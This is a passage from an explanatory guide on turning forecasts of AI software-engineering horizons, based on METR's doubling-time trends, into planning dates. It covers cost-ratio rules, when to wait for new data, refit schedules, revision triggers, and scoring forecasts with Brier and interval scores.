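Shops use the same calculation to decide how much perishable stock to order. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a client doesn't need exact figures for either. The table applies the rule to the worked forecast, treating the arrival of the one-year horizon as the event. A real client would first add the delays for reliability, messier work and adoption.

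| Costs | Percentile | Planning date |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness costs nine times as much | 10th | March 2028 |
| Lateness costs four times as much | 20th | May 2028 |
| Equal | 50th | January 2029 |
| Earliness costs three times as much | 75th | December 2029 |
| Earliness costs nine times as much | 90th | September 2030 |
| Earliness costs over 19 times as much | Above 95th | None within five years |

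A public body may need a reporting rule in force before the systems it covers arrive. If it estimates that each month the rule is late would cost £400,000 and each month it is early would cost £100,000, it should plan for May 2028. A training company would lose £150,000 for each month it launched a new course too early and £50,000 for each month too late, so it should plan for December 2029, a year and a half later.

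Neither client should plan for the median date, January 2029. Planning for it would cost the public body about £600,000 more on average than planning for May 2028, and the training company about £230,000 more than planning for December 2029.

The rule gives the date by which the client should be ready, so if the public body needs a year to prepare, it has to begin in May 2027. The rule also assumes that costs build up steadily. A client with a single deadline, such as a tender that is held every four years, should instead compare the expected cost of each date it could choose.

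Clients who mainly fear being late have less reason to worry about disagreement between forecasters. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these percentiles for the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers:

| Forecaster | 10th | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
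| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A client planning for the 10th percentile would have got dates within five months of each other from the three forecasters. Their 90th-percentile dates were 40 years apart, so a client who mainly fears preparing too early has to decide which forecaster to believe. All three have since moved to earlier dates, but this pattern is common.

Advisers sometimes move the forecast itself earlier "to be safe", which double-counts the harm of being late. Suppose an adviser gave the public body a median of May 2028, with a range of the same relative width. The body would apply its own four-to-one ratio and plan for December 2027, although under the original forecast the event has less than a 2% chance of happening by then.

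### Steps that pay in every case

If the doubling time stays fixed, METR's growth rates put the one-year horizon in mid-2028, early 2029 or early 2030, depending on the window of data used. Some preparations are worth making even if the latest date is right. Clearer tickets help human engineers as well as agents. A record of how long jobs take and how often they go wrong is useful to any manager, and a break clause in a three-year contract is usually cheap compared with two years of unwanted service. A hiring freeze, by contrast, is worthwhile only if AI arrives early.

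Shortening the preparation is often the most valuable of these steps. If a firm cuts its security approval from nine months to three, it can make every later decision with six more months of evidence.

The larger commitments can come in stages. The public body might spend three months and £50,000 drafting its rule, four months and £150,000 on consultation and a pilot, and five months and £800,000 on staff and systems. If it started in May 2027, it would not commit the £800,000 until December. If METR's results had been weak by then, it could pause after spending a fifth of the money.

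### When to wait for the next measurement

Waiting has value only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose a firm can spend £600,000 on retraining that will save £1.5 million if models reach a one-year horizon by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. The worked forecast gives that a 47% chance, so spending the money now has an expected gain of £105,000.

Suppose that eight months of new results would either raise the chance to 80% or cut it to 25%. The first outcome must have a probability of 40%, since the two chances, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 47%. A firm that waits would spend the money only after the first outcome, when the expected gain would be £600,000. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 40% of £600,000, or £240,000, which is £135,000 more than committing today. The firm should wait if the delay costs less than £135,000, even though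 committing now looks profitable.

A single quarter rarely provides that much information. The slowest and fastest trends from METR's three windows differ by 0.19 doublings a month, so their forecasts are 0.6 doublings apart after three months and 1.5 after eight. One unusual model can easily make a forecast miss by 0.75 doublings, so the first quarter's results would hardly distinguish the two trends. By eight months, the gap between them is twice that error.

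### How often to refit the curve

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows by about 80% in a quarter. If it grows as predicted, the forecast date doesn't change. Refitting once a quarter, on a day fixed in advance, is enough to catch a change of pace without reacting to every release. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned quarterly updates, although the next one slipped to August.

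Refitting the curve after every announcement would be exhausting. METR's log shows that it added new models on seven days between 19 December 2025 and 8 May 2026. METR also corrected the mistake in its fitting method during that period. A client who changed its budget each time would have done so about every three weeks.

One model can change a short-window slope a lot. If a new model is *e* doublings above the existing line, the slope changes by:

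*e* × *D* ÷ (*Q* × (1 + 1/*n* + *D*²/*Q*))

Here *n* is the number of older models, *Q* is the spread of their release dates (as in the earlier formulas), and *D* is the gap between their average release date and the new model's. A long window has a much larger *Q*, so a new model changes the slope less.

The next table shows the effect of adding one model on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The last three rows use seven of METR's frontier models, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The first row also includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and starts from METR's published doubling time.

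| Window starts | Models | Doubling time before | New model one doubling above the line | New model one doubling below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 197 days | 192 days | 201 days |
| 2023 | 7 | 131 days | 124 days | 139 days |
| 2024 | 5 | 90 days | 83 days | 99 days |
| 2025 | 4 | 120 days | 96 days | 161 days |

For a target six doublings away, the strong model would bring the date forward by almost five months in the 2025 window but by less than one month in the 2019 window. These figures include only the effect of the change in slope.

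At METR's corrected figure of about 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would have had a less extreme effect, shortening the doubling time from 120 to 109 days in the 2025 window and from 131 to 125 days in the 2023 window. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, used the shortest possible window. It calculated a doubling time of 49 days from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 394 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 870 minutes 56 days later. The blog's accelerating curve reached a 60-hour horizon in July 2026. METR's longest measurement in November was 27 hours, on its newer tasks.

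Two strong releases in a row are better evidence than one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) gives an example. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 beat the author's expectations, but the author updated only a little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. The author updated more when Opus 4.6 beat expectations that had already been raised.

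### Triggers written in advance

Between quarterly refits, an adviser should reopen the forecast only for reasons agreed beforehand. Otherwise, the adviser may be tempted to call a surprising result a breakthrough if it supports their view and noise if it doesn't.

One such reason is a frontier result outside the forecast's 80% range for that date. For May 2027, the worked forecast implies a range of roughly 35 to 160 hours for METR's longest horizon. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would miss its 80% range one time in five, so a single miss should lead to a review, not an automatic change. The client statement's limits for November 2027, 100 and 470 hours, are stricter, and the worked forecast gives about a 40% chance that the result will fall outside them. That chance is acceptable for a yearly review but too high for an alarm.

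A change in the task suite is another reason to revise the date, since METR (2026) ranks the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. The software that runs the tests matters too. When METR ran its original tasks on a new system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were well within the intervals, but the first equals a month and a half of progress at the November pace. The adviser should fit the curve to the old and new results separately and tell the client how much of any change in the date comes from the change in the test.

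The forecast also needs a review when the test saturates. A simple warning sign is a 95% interval whose upper bound is more than ten times its lower bound. Opus 4.5's interval was that wide on METR's original tasks, and Opus 4.6's was that wide on the expanded set, while GPT-5's upper bound was only about four times its lower bound on both. Once this warning sign appears, the adviser should keep the old growth rate, widen the range and look for a harder test, because refitting to the newest points would give them too much weight.

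A trigger needs a named measure and someone to decide whether it has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take further safety measures, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI. In November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The same week, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

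### Scoring past forecasts

The adviser should keep a log of every forecast, including its date, the exact event, the percentiles, the curves and their weights, and the newest measurement at the time. The adviser should add corrections as new entries, so that nobody can edit an old forecast to make it look more accurate.

For a yes-or-no event, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

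The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In August, the AI Futures Project's model gave November's 1.7-fold speed-up a chance of less than 4%. If METR's central estimate is right, the speed-up happened and a 4% forecast scores 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25. If the speed-up had not happened, the 4% forecast would have scored 0.002.

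For a range, the interval score adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range:

score = width + (2 ÷ *α*) × distance outside the range

Here *α* is the probability that the forecaster left outside the range. Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours left out 40%, so *α* is 0.4 and the multiplier is 5. The table compares this range with a much wider one, from 5 to 200 hours, and gives width and distance in doublings.

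| Outcome | Score for 15 to 40 hours | Score for 5 to 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, METR's November figure | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 hours, Cotra's revised guess in March | 8.0 | 5.3 |

The narrow range scores better if it contains the outcome, and worse if it misses by more than about 0.8 doublings. One score is weak evidence of skill because luck can easily decide it. It is fairer to compare the adviser's average score over many forecasts with that of a simple rule, such as assuming the last two years' doubling time will continue.

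A forecaster also has to choose the scoring method before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always pick the most favorable one. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace after grouping predictions by category. Scoring each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figures.

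### Revision and trust

Frequent revisions can make a client stop listening, especially if each one is presented as a new headline date. The AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed their dates back in December 2025, then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026. In August they felt "somewhat more confident" because their modelling and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply. They were right to publish the change, but a client who had treated the August dates as settled would have had good reason to be annoyed.

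If a client can predict that the next revision will move the planning date earlier again, the adviser should have moved it further the first time. Three revisions in the same direction don't prove this, since three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time, but six would be hard to explain as luck, since six tosses do so only about 3% of the time.

The opposite fault is to keep a date because changing it is awkward. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". The newspapers that later reported a delay measured it from 2027, so the team had to spend part of the time it had saved correcting them.

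Keeping the planning date separate from the forecast lets an adviser revise the forecast honestly without disrupting the client each time. Reasonable changes to the weights moved the worked forecast's median by up to nine months but its 10th percentile by no more than two, so a client who plans for an early percentile can often keep the same plan when the forecast is revised. The adviser and client can also agree to change the planning date only if a refit would move it by more than, say, three months. That threshold should be smaller for a client with a short lead time, who can act on a small change.

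### The adviser's incentives

Advisers don't always gain from being accurate. A consultant who tells a firm that AI will do its work by next year will find it easier to sell a transformation programme than one who says 2030. A forecast of "in the next few years" is so vague that the adviser will probably never have to explain a miss. Clients also tend to blame advisers more for warning them too late than for getting them to spend too early, because early spending can pass as prudence.

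Scoring forecasts with the Brier score discourages exaggeration, because advisers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an adviser believes that an event has a 30% chance but says 60% to win the work. The expected score is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36, or 0.30. Saying 30% would have given 0.21, and lower is better. A client can deal with vagueness by refusing to pay for a forecast that nobody could score. Paying for the forecast separately from any follow-on work, or hiring a different firm for that work, also reduces the temptation to distort the forecast.

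Other people in the debate also have interests. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave only a little weight to researchers at AI companies who say that automated research is coming soon, noting that many other researchers expect it later. The AI Futures Project also has a cause, since its November update argues for an urgent pause in frontier development. Its advocacy doesn't make its dates wrong, and anyone can score the percentiles it publishes.

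A source with a stake in the outcome is harder to check when its evidence is confidential. When METR assessed Anthropic, it let the company redact any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on what was removed. An adviser who relies on a supplier's private data can ask for the same terms. If the supplier refuses, the adviser can show the client the planning date with and without that evidence.
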